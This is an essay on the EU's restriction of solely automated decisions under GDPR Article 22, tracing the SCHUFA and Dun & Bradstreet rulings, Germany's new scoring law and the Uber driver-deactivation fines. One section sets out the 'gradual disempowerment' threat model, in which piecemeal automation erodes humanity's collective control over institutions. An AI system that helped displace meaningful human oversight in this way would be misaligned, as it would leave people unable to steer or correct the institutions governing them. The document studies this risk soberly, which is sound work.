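# Rights against solely automated decisions and the protection of collective human control

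## The right, its exceptions and the question of collective control

A solely automated decision is a decision about a person in which no human has a meaningful part. For example, software may reject a loan application, stop a benefit payment or screen out a job candidate without anyone considering the case. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main law on personal data, restricts such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects. By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires people to supervise certain AI systems while they run, and Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a United Nations treaty, gives citizens a right to take part in public affairs. In *From digital rights to international human rights*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany (2023) finds versions of the Article 22 right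 outside Europe, in China's data protection law of 2021, consumer laws of several US states and an African Union convention that entered into force in 2023.

Article 22 protects people individually. Some researchers now worry that, through many small handovers to AI, people could collectively lose the ability to steer the institutions that govern their lives, without anyone seizing power. They call this gradual disempowerment, and no single decision would reveal it. Whether a right like Article 22 offers any protection against it depends a good deal on how the right works.

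### A refused credit card

A bank in Germany used software that rejected a customer's credit card application. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, the customer had a good credit history and a high income, and asked for an explanation, but the bank would not give comprehensible reasons. In May 2023, BlnBDI's *Computer sagt Nein* (2023) announced that the Berlin data protection commissioner had fined the bank €300,000 for its lack of transparency. Hamburg's commissioner dealt with a very similar case two years later. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that a financial company's algorithms had rejected several creditworthy card applicants, and that the company did not properly answer their requests for reasons. The company accepted a fine of €492,000, which the commissioner had set lower because it cooperated and improved its process.

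Article 15 of the GDPR (official text on EUR-Lex) entitles an applicant in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences of the processing. Article 22 adds the right to have a person at the bank take up the case, to give that person their point of view, and to contest the decision. The bank must report what it has done about the request within one month, or within three if the matter is complex or there are many requests. If it does nothing, it must explain why and tell the applicant how to complain to a regulator or go to court.

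These rights give a credit card applicant an explanation and a human review, but they don't guarantee approval, since the reviewer may reach the same decision as the software. Both German fines were also for failing to explain decisions, which is a narrower fault than letting software make them.

### From a French ban to a European right

The rule began in France in 1978, with a law on data processing, data files and individual liberties. By Shany's account, it banned sole reliance on automated profiling in certain decisions about human conduct. In *France*, a chapter for the research group AlgorithmWatch, the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril calls the ban unconditional and adds that the same law prohibited credit scores. The law also required prior authorisation for databases of people, but a 2011 parliamentary review cited by Kayser-Bril found that over a quarter of police databases had none.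 The state later legalised those databases.

At France's insistence, the European Community included a similar rule in its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 required member states to give every person the right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or significant effects and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of the person, such as their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Very few countries had such a rule before then.

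Article 15's reputation as a dead letter is weak evidence that it was badly designed, because compliance with the Directive as a whole was poor. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, attribute this to fines so low that few companies bothered to comply.

The GDPR, adopted in 2016 and enforceable from May 2018, replaced the Directive and brought much larger fines. Its Article 22 kept the core of the Directive's Article 15 but added a right to human intervention, a limit on the use of sensitive data, and an exception for decisions to which the person explicitly consents. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a book chapter comparing the two provisions, concludes that Article 22 is stronger on its face, but raises doubts about how much difference this makes.

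### How Article 22 works

Under the GDPR, the data subject is the person the data concern, and the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In the credit card cases, the applicant is the data subject and the bank is the controller. Paragraph 1 gives the data subject "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. That wording sets four conditions, and a case must meet all of them.

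The right applies only if there is a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but Recital 71, in its explanatory preamble, extends it to a "measure" and gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruiting over the internet without human intervention. These are easy cases because one organisation both runs the software and rejects the applicant. It is harder to say who has decided what when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

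Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a bank employee reads a computer's credit assessment and then decides whether to lend, the decision is only partly automated and is not covered. A controller could try to escape the rule by paying someone to click "confirm", so lawyers ask whether the human involvement is meaningful, which requires a person with the authority, information and time to reach a different result. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, doubts that the distinction between full and partial automation matches the danger very well. People tend to follow a machine's output even when they have reason not to (automation bias), and doing so is also a convenient way to avoid blame.

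The processing must be automated. This includes profiling, which Recital 71 describes as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as work performance, health, economic situation, reliability or movements. Article 15 of the Directive covered only processing intended for this kind of evaluation. Article 22 includes profiling as one case, so its wording, at least, is broader.

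Finally, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone unemployment benefit changes their legal position. Refusing them a credit card does not, but Recital 71 treats the refusal of credit online as significant enough. Slight effects fall outside Article 22, and the test applies to each decision separately. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that many small decisions can add up to a large effect, as when automated pricing consistently charges certain groups more. Each price might be too trivial for Article 22 even though the combined effect is significant.

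Paragraph 2 lifts the restriction if the decision is necessary for the controller to enter into or perform a contract with the data subject, if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the data subject has given explicit consent. Recital 71 mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as something a law might authorise. Depending on how broadly they are read, the contract and consent exceptions could together cover much of ordinary commercial life.

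Under paragraph 3, the credit card applicant could obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. These safeguards are the minimum for decisions made under the contract and consent exceptions. When a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards, so a legislature has some room to decide what a person gets in place of a human decision. Recital 71 lists human intervention among the safeguards for every case. It also includes an explanation of the decision and says that solely automated measures should not concern children, but Article 22 mentions neither an explanation nor children.

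Paragraph 4 deals with sensitive data, which include data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Even where one of the three exceptions applies, a controller may not base the decision on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must be in place in both cases. EU or national law may also provide that a person's consent cannot lift the ban on processing sensitive data. Legislators therefore had a model for a protection that individuals cannot waive, but they did not extend it to Article 22 as a whole.

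Lawyers disagreed for years about whether paragraph 1 is a prohibition or a right that the data subject must invoke. The Court of Justice of the EU chose the prohibition reading in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. On that reading, the controller may not make the decision outside the three exceptions, even if the data subject does not object. On the other reading, the controller may go ahead until the data subject invokes the right. Shany takes this second view when he describes the exceptions as exceptions to an "opt out rule". He has some support in the text, because Article 22 refers to a right and is in the chapter on the rights of the data subject. But the exceptions support the prohibition reading, since a controller would hardly need explicit consent if silence were enough to make a decision lawful. Recital 71 also says that such decision-making "should be allowed" in certain cases,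 which suggests that it is otherwise forbidden. The Hamburg commissioner also reads the GDPR in this stricter sense and says that such decisions are lawful only under narrow conditions.

The difference between a prohibition and a right that people must invoke matters in practice because most people never learn that software decided their case. The right does nothing for them until they invoke it, while a prohibition requires the controller to act first.

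### Gradual disempowerment

The argument that gives Article 22 a wider significance comes from AI safety research and does not draw on data protection law. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why large social systems such as the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but the systems also serve people because they cannot run without human participation. Kulveit and colleagues think this second, implicit influence may be more important, though it is easy to overlook because it has always been present.

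The state needs taxpayers, so it has a reason to educate people and keep them productive. It needs soldiers and police, who may refuse orders and who come from the population those orders affect. It also needs officials and judges, who use discretion in applying the law. Even a dictatorship has to staff its security services. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue as a sign of what happens when this dependence weakens, because a government that does not need its citizens' taxes tends to be less responsive to them. The economy similarly depends on people as both producers and buyers. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it.

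AI could remove the dependence in stages. For example, an agency might automate its routine claims because that is cheaper and more consistent, a company might let software choose suppliers because its competitors do, and a parliament might use AI to draft complicated bills. Each step can be lawful and bring real benefits. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a highly automated state might have less petty corruption and better public services. Anyone who holds back risks losing out to those who automate. After enough steps, elections and oversight boards may still exist while the institutions have less and less need to respond to them. This could happen even if no AI system sought power and every one did what its operator asked.

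Kulveit and colleagues doubt that an institution still under human control could correct the others. If the state taxed the profits of AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, that would replace lost wages. But it would also turn the economic problem into a political one, because the state would no longer depend on its citizens for revenue, while they would depend on the state for their living.

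The strength of this argument is open to dispute. It relies on incentives and historical analogies without measuring the effect itself, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that there is little to measure it against. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August 2026, observes that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, because if AI stalls at a level where institutions still need many people, much of the implicit influence survives.

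A more optimistic view is that a decline in relative power need not harm anyone. Aristocrats lost influence in the industrial revolution without necessarily living worse, and most individuals today are far weaker than the society around them yet live safely under its laws. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay prosperous for a long time while losing influence, but they count the loss of influence as a harm in itself. Legal rights also cannot be assumed to protect people from this loss, because courts, regulators and legislatures are among the institutions whose dependence on people is in doubt.

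### One person's right and a good that all share

Article 22 gives individuals a right. An applicant for a credit card can decide alone whether to use it, and using it obtains a review of that one application. Collective human control, by contrast, is something people have or lack together, like clean air or an honest electoral roll, and nobody can secure it by looking after only their own case.

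Individual consent can settle what happens to the person who gives it, but not effects that fall on everyone. Suppose a million customers each accept automated lending decisions because the answer comes faster. Each gives up little and may be choosing sensibly. The banks then need far fewer loan officers, which changes the economy for the customers who never agreed as well as for those who did. The right also may not cover cases where a ministry has an AI system draft a bill or a company has one allocate its investments. The result need not be a decision about any particular person, so there may be no data subject who can invoke the right.

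Yet individual rights sometimes protect shared goods. A vote belongs to one person, and elections work because many people cast theirs. Unlike an opt-out, Article 22 read as a prohibition binds every bank in the EU, so a bank that keeps people in charge of lending does not have to fear a local rival that dismisses them. This helps somewhat, because competition drives much of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, although competition from outside the Union remains. Hoofnagle and colleagues see a clear policy preference in the GDPR for keeping humans in the loop. If the law makes institutions employ people who can refuse, then institutions will go on needing people, at least for those decisions. The wider value of Article 22 depends on whether this is enough to preserve control that people can only have together, when each of them holds the right separately and can give it up alone.

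## The SCHUFA credit score: when a machine's output is the decision

In German lending, one company often calculates a credit score and another acts on it. Banks and landlords buy information about people's creditworthiness from SCHUFA, a private company. According to Huertas (2026), in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany. Its products include a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan. SCHUFA calculates the score by grouping the person with others who have similar characteristics and assuming that the person will behave as those others have.

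After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman whom the court papers call OQ, the lender refused her a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

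OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which doubted SCHUFA's argument because in practice the score normally determined whether a lender would deal with someone. In October 2021 it asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether calculating a score is already a solely automated decision if the agency passes the score to another company that "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

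### Why the score is the decision

The CJEU answered yes in December 2023. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court examined three conditions, treating "solely" and "automated" as a single condition.

The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, such as the probability that someone will pay, and cited Recital 71 in support.

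The judges then found in one paragraph that the decision was based solely on automated processing, since everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. They asked whether the scoring was automated, not whether a person at the bank had handled the refusal. A case therefore stays within Article 22 even if a loan officer reads the score and signs the letter.

The CJEU considered the bank's behaviour under the third condition, the effect on the applicant. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. Since the score played "a determining role" in granting credit, the CJEU held that producing it significantly affected the applicant and was itself the decision.

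The judges supported this reading by reasoning that, if the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would have made no automated decision. It would then escape the safeguards in Article 22, and OQ could not demand an explanation from it. The bank might have made an automated decision, but it generally could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Two companies could thus avoid the rule by dividing the work between them.

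The CJEU also settled the dispute about whether Article 22 is a prohibition. It called the provision "a prohibition in principle" and said that a person need not individually invoke a breach of it. SCHUFA had to show that one of the exceptions applied.

The ruling put the legal basis of German credit scoring in doubt. The only national law that might have authorised it, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, regulated the use of scores but not their production. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this was enough. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but warned that if section 31 was incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would automatically breach Article 22.

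SCHUFA's duties therefore depend, awkwardly, on how its customers use the score. The same score for the same person is a decision at a bank that follows it but only information at a bank that treats it as a minor factor. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, observed within days of the judgment that the court had left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it.

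### What counts as an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. When CK sought an explanation, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had apparently reached the opposite result.

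An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not explained itself properly, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, thought the agency had done enough. CK went to court again, and an expert appointed by the Vienna Administrative Court wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used, the formula, and the value it had given CK for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the surrounding twelve months, so that CK could check its account.

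In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, an applicant might learn that one fewer unpaid bill would have led to acceptance. The agency also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the one it had shown her, and could not use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse.

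The judges found this right in Article 15, read together with Recital 71. They reasoned that people cannot usefully contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

The agency had also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. If the secret is genuine, the applicant may still have to rely on the regulator or court to confirm that the explanation matches the calculation.

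The two judgments soon had practical effects. PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the Wiesbaden court found in November 2025 that SCHUFA had failed to explain the factors and weights behind a score of 85.96%. The consumer in that case had also failed to get a loan.

### How much reliance is enough

The CJEU set no percentage threshold for "draws strongly". The facts of the case were fairly extreme, since a low score nearly always led to refusal, and national courts have had to decide less obvious cases.

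German courts have mostly required a real decision about the particular person. OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) holds that it is not enough that a score might influence a decision. OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025) would not allow a claim to stop automated scoring unless the claimant could point to a decision that had rested at least decisively on the score. *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (2025) adds that a score the agency sends to nobody has no effect on the person.

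Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), takes the same approach. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court found that a poor score could lead such a company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled the lower court's ruling in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that anyone had made such a decision about him.

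This requirement is hard for applicants to meet because the bank holds the evidence. On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it easier. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it had calculated their scores, and the appeal court in Dresden had ordered it to disclose the weights of the main criteria. According to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026), the Federal Court overturned those rulings and sent the cases back to Dresden because nobody had established whether the claimants had suffered a disadvantage connected with the scores.

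But the judges also told claimants how they could succeed. They need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an adverse decision at around the same time (Berliner Zeitung, *Schufa-Urteil*, 2026). Courts will then presume that the score was decisive, though SCHUFA can rebut the presumption (*Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*, 2026). Presumably it would need evidence that the company had other reasons, so its best defence would be to show that the company had really considered the case. The judges also found that SCHUFA's answers from 2023, mostly tables of scores and probabilities, were inadequate for anyone who does have the right to an explanation.

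The lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects to the requirement of a disadvantage. People can find out how SCHUFA weighs its criteria only after they have lost a loan or a flat because of their score, which in her view turns a right to oversee the system into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. The objection is persuasive, but the Federal Court had little room to avoid the requirement. The CJEU had made this right to an explanation depend on there being an automated decision, and a score that has influenced nothing is hard to describe as one.

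### Drafts, rankings and advice

All these cases are about credit scores. Applying them to an AI system that drafts letters, ranks candidates or advises an official is an extrapolation, but their reasoning gives some guidance.

Ranking job applicants is the closest case to credit scoring. If software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, the ranking has settled the matter for the other 480 as firmly as a low credit score would, and the recruiter's name on the rejection should make no difference. The same ranking can therefore be a decision about those 480 but only advice about the top 20, provided the recruiter reads their applications properly and chooses on other grounds. The SCHUFA judgment is consistent with this, because the CJEU's finding about "almost all cases" concerned low scores, and the court did not need to find that a high score guaranteed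 a loan.

The ruling is harder to apply to drafts. If a benefits official signs nearly every refusal letter that an AI system writes, the draft looks much like a SCHUFA score. But the agency would probably run the system itself, so the claimant would know whom to ask for an explanation, which weakens one of the CJEU's reasons. The other reason still applies, because treating the draft as mere preparation would let an agency escape Article 22 by adding a signature.

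When a system gives advice, a high rate of agreement does not prove that the person relied on it. A careful doctor and an accurate diagnostic system may agree 95% of the time because both are usually right. The informative cases are those where the system is wrong or the person had reasons to disagree. A court would want to know whether the reviewer's involvement was meaningful and whether reviewers ever departed from the advice. These questions call for experiments as much as legal analysis. The presumption based on timing would help less here, because every signature comes soon after the advice, whether or not the reviewer thought about it.

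### Germany's new scoring law

Germany has since replaced the provision that the CJEU questioned. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), passed in April, adds a section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act, effective 20 November 2026. An earlier government bill had proposed a section 37a in response to the SCHUFA judgment, but it lapsed.

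Section 37a uses the exception in Article 22 for decisions that national law authorises. It lifts the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision for two kinds of score: those that predict a person's behaviour for the purpose of a contract, and credit agencies' scores of ability and willingness to pay. As conditions of this exemption, agencies may not score children or use sensitive data, age, sex, names, addresses, social media data or payments into and out of bank accounts to produce a score.

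Anyone can ask the company that produced a score which data and criteria it used, how it weighted the most influential ones, how meaningful the score is and who received it. People can also contest a decision based on a score, give their own view and have a natural person decide. The right to a decision by a natural person is more definite than the right to "human intervention" in Article 22, but the section does not prohibit that person from relying on the same score again.

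The new law's duty to disclose applies to companies that produce scores of the kinds the section covers, and it does not depend on a refused contract. The text therefore supports Reuters, which reports that people would not need to suffer a disadvantage before they could learn the weights. Hubrig instead expects the law to keep the Federal Court's threshold, which requires a disadvantage.

The agencies disagree about the reform. In the parliamentary lobbying register, Schufa welcomed the earlier bill as a secure legal framework for scoring in *Umsetzung der Transparenzanforderungen gewährleisten, Klarstellung d. Zweckbegrenzung der zur Score-Erstellung genutzten Daten* (2024). Its competitor CRIF called parts of the draft contrary to EU law in *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024). The SCHUFA judgment gives such an objection some support, because the CJEU said that member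 states may not add their own rules to several of the GDPR's general grounds for processing data, including consent and contract. The new section could therefore also come before the CJEU.

In March 2026, SCHUFA also introduced a new score with twelve criteria. Blasek (2025) had counted more than 250 behind its older scores for six industries. Hubrig is not reassured by the change, citing reporting from July 2026 that SCHUFA kept an archive of millions of outdated records, which it did not mention to people who asked for their data. SCHUFA said it needed the archive to develop its scoring methods. In October, under pressure, it announced that it would disclose those records too.

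### Following the influence

For collective human control, the most useful part of the SCHUFA judgment is that its test depends on what influences a decision, regardless of who signs it. The CJEU's test can therefore detect some gradual disempowerment, at least in lending, that a test based on signatures would miss entirely. It also covers the supplier whose score shapes decisions at many banks at once and who therefore holds much of the power.

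Treating Article 22 as a prohibition also lets regulators enforce it even if no applicant complains. In the national cases, by contrast, individual claimants had to show that a particular decision had gone against them, and the Munich court would not rule in the abstract on whether future credit reports would be lawful.

Other legal routes have broader effects. Section 37a bans whole categories of data for everyone, and parliament could pass it without waiting for an injured applicant. A paper of the Bayerischer Landtag (2026) reports that the regional court in Lübeck asked the CJEU in September 2025 whether companies may send customer data to credit agencies en masse without consent. If the CJEU ruled that they may not, agencies would lose much of the data they use to score people, even if their customers used the scores carefully.

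The CJEU's test applies only to decisions about identifiable people. If a health ministry always closes the hospitals that an AI system ranks lowest, it draws on the system as strongly as a bank draws on a SCHUFA score, but no patient can invoke Article 22.

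## Uber's automated driver deactivations

A group of 171 French Uber drivers complained together, whereas people in the German and Austrian credit cases went to court over decisions about themselves. In August 2026, the drivers' complaint led to a fine of €824,990,000. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* ranks it as the second-largest fine under the GDPR, behind Meta's €1.2 billion fine. Meta was fined for sending Facebook users' data to the United States, so Uber's fine is the largest for automated decisions.

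Uber drivers get their work through an account in the company's app and can't earn from Uber without one. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) describes software that monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings between 2018 and 2022 and deactivated accounts automatically. The software temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud because they seemed to take unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accept trips without intending to complete them. Low ratings could also lead to temporary deactivation, or to permanent deactivation if they persisted.

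### From a French complaint to a Dutch fine

The drivers turned to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection regulator, says the Ligue complained on their behalf in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021. The Ligue objected to the deactivations, to how Uber informed drivers, and to its transfers of their data outside the EU. Because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, the case passed to the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The Dutch investigation began in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

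The complaint led to three fines. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) imposed a €10 million fine over transparency, including guidance that Uber gave drivers only in English. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024) imposed €290 million for the data transfers. The third fine, over deactivations, followed on 17 August 2026, about six years after the Ligue first complained.

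The Dutch authority found that Uber had made solely automated decisions in breach of Article 22 and had not properly told drivers about them. The CNIL, which examined the draft decision, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*).

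The finding on temporary deactivations may be the hardest part for other companies to comply with. Uber says its fraud suspensions were usually brief, but the Dutch authority counted them as decisions with significant effects because the driver's income stopped immediately. If a person must review the case first, a company cannot let software freeze an account and have an employee check it afterward, even if that check soon restores the account. A company could reasonably object to waiting for a review when a driver is dangerous, but the known examples here were padded fares and abandoned trips, where a short delay would have done little harm.

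### Uber's reply

Uber called the fine disproportionate and appealed. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, confirmed the appeal in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published on 8 October 2026, and said there was no final court decision yet.

The main factual dispute is about permanent deactivations. The Dutch authority says that software sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings, but Uber told Reuters that it had never automated such decisions. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) instead reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would suggest that it once did. The article draws on the statement to Reuters, so "never" is probably the more accurate report of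 Uber's position.

The technology site IO+ expects regulators and courts to look to the appeal for guidance on when human review is meaningful (*Uber fined €825M*, 2026). The appeal may offer less guidance than that, because the Dutch authority found that nobody had reviewed the deactivations, and the court might only have to decide whether a person was involved at all. It would consider whether the review was meaningful if Uber proved that employees had approved the permanent deactivations and the authority replied that their approval was a formality.

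Uber also argues that the practice affected few people, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud, so dividing the fine by it, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, is misleading. The fraud suspensions were a large part of the case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*). The Dutch authority has not published a total, so outsiders cannot tell how many drivers lost income.

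The number also weakens Uber's position, because if only 126 European drivers a year lost their accounts over ratings, having someone review each case first would have cost the company very little.

Uber says its policies now include human review and a way for drivers to dispute a suspension. The Dutch authority accepts that the violations have stopped.

### The Amsterdam rulings of 2023

Before the Dutch investigation began, other drivers had taken Uber to court in Amsterdam. Uber had accused them of fraud and closed their accounts, but in these cases it said people had made the decisions.

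According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber told the district court that its software detected possible fraud and a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience. Uber said two members of the team had to agree before it deactivated an account. In March 2021 the district court accepted this explanation and found that the human involvement was meaningful.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023. Uber said that two employees had approved the decisions, but the court considered the reviews "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers with a member who assisted the drivers. The decisions were therefore solely automated. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, Uber accused the drivers of fraud without contacting them personally. The law firm BDK Advokati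 says that Uber told four drivers that the deactivation was final.

A reviewer who never hears from the driver may lack the information needed to reach a different result from the software. For example, the software might flag a driver for a long detour that was caused by a closed road. If the route data does not show the closure, a second reviewer looking at the same data would miss it too. Requiring two people to agree helps only if at least one of them can get information that the software did not have.

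The Court of Appeal decided this on the facts, so another company with similar procedures could still win if it had evidence that its reviewers investigated properly. Records of reviewers rejecting the software's flags would be especially useful. But under the ruling, a company cannot escape Article 22 merely by describing a procedure that involves people.

The court issued two other rulings on the same day. One concerned the systems that Uber used to match drivers with passengers, set prices in advance and calculate average ratings. The other concerned Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, the Ola drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the allocation of rides, among other things. The legal scholar Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that, across the three cases, the court granted most of the drivers'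 requests for information about how the algorithms worked. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that the court also refused to let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

The exception for decisions necessary for a contract would not have justified refusing the requests for an explanation, because the right to an explanation applies even when an exception makes the decision lawful. In its public reply to the 2026 fine, Uber relied on human review rather than the contract exception, although it may make other arguments in its appeal.

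Uber did not immediately give the drivers an explanation after they won their case. In October 2023, the district court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the Court of Appeal's order. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the ruling concerned two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, and that a further €4,000 would accrue for each day of delay. The penalty was equivalent to 146 days at that rate. After a district court case, an appeal and another round of litigation, the two drivers were still waiting to learn why software had ended their work.

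### How one complaint became a European case

The French drivers' complaint depended partly on individual rights. Before the Dutch investigation, the Swiss digital rights group PersonalData.io helped drivers seek data about the algorithmic decisions that affected their work. One driver's data might show only that an account closed after a fraud alert, but data from many drivers can show that the software treats them all the same way, which is much stronger evidence of an automated system.

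Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to a regulator for them, if it works in the public interest and is active in data protection. The drivers did not each have to draft a complaint or hire a lawyer, and none had to act alone against the company that supplied their work. A regulator can also demand internal evidence from the company. Article 80 also allows, but does not require, member states to let such organisations complain without anyone's authorisation.

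The complaint then went through the GDPR's "one-stop shop". When a company operates in several EU countries, the regulator in the country of its main establishment leads the investigation and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned. They can object to the draft, and the European Data Protection Board settles any disputes the regulators cannot resolve. Here, the CNIL helped analyse both the evidence and the draft decision. A complaint by French drivers could therefore lead to a decision about Uber's conduct elsewhere in Europe, without drivers in each country having to file new complaints.

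The disadvantage is that everyone depends on the speed of one regulator. More than five years passed between the start of the Dutch investigation and the decision on deactivations. A driver in Paris could do little to hurry the Dutch regulator, and the French one, the CNIL, could not simply take over.

For breaches of data subjects' rights, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was roughly €1.78 billion. The actual fine was about 1.85% of turnover and more than 1,400 times the penalty that the two drivers won in 2023, which gives some idea of how much pressure a regulator can add to what individuals achieve in court.

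But an administrative fine does not compensate the drivers, so they have to sue for damages. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action. In a separate case in 2026, the Dutch foundation WIE International sued Uber on behalf of everyone who had completed a trip through its driver app since 1 December 2020 in any of seven countries, including France, Poland and the UK. Dutch law allows foundations to bring such claims for people with similar interests. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, alleges that Uber breaks Article 22 when its software decides how much drivers earn per trip and which driver is offered a ride. The foundation wants Uber to stop, destroy the data it used for these systems and pay damages.

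WIE International hired the economic consultancy Oxera to estimate the losses. Oxera's preliminary report found that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the UK dataset, 66.7% lost income, with an average loss of £5,337. The figures come from a claimant's consultancy, and no court has ruled on them. By Oxera's estimate, slightly more than half of the drivers in the Dutch dataset did not lose money, so the system may have shifted income between drivers as well as from drivers to Uber.

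This claim is harder to win than a case about deactivations, because the foundation would have to persuade the court to consider the combined effects of many small decisions about rides and fares. If the foundation succeeds, Article 22 would apply to how Uber manages its workforce day to day, which affects far more people than account closures do.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has also adopted a law for people who work through apps, the Platform Work Directive (EU 2024/2831). Its Article 10 requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision. The rule covers self-employed people as well as employees, which matters because companies often dispute that drivers are employees.

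Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to many of the same decisions, but a company could try to rely on its exceptions for contracts and explicit consent. Article 10 of the Directive has no such exceptions, so a driver cannot give up the right to a human decision by accepting Uber's terms. The driver also does not have to prove that a suspension was serious enough for the right to apply. The Directive thus gives a whole category of decisions the kind of protection that the GDPR gives only in part, for sensitive data.

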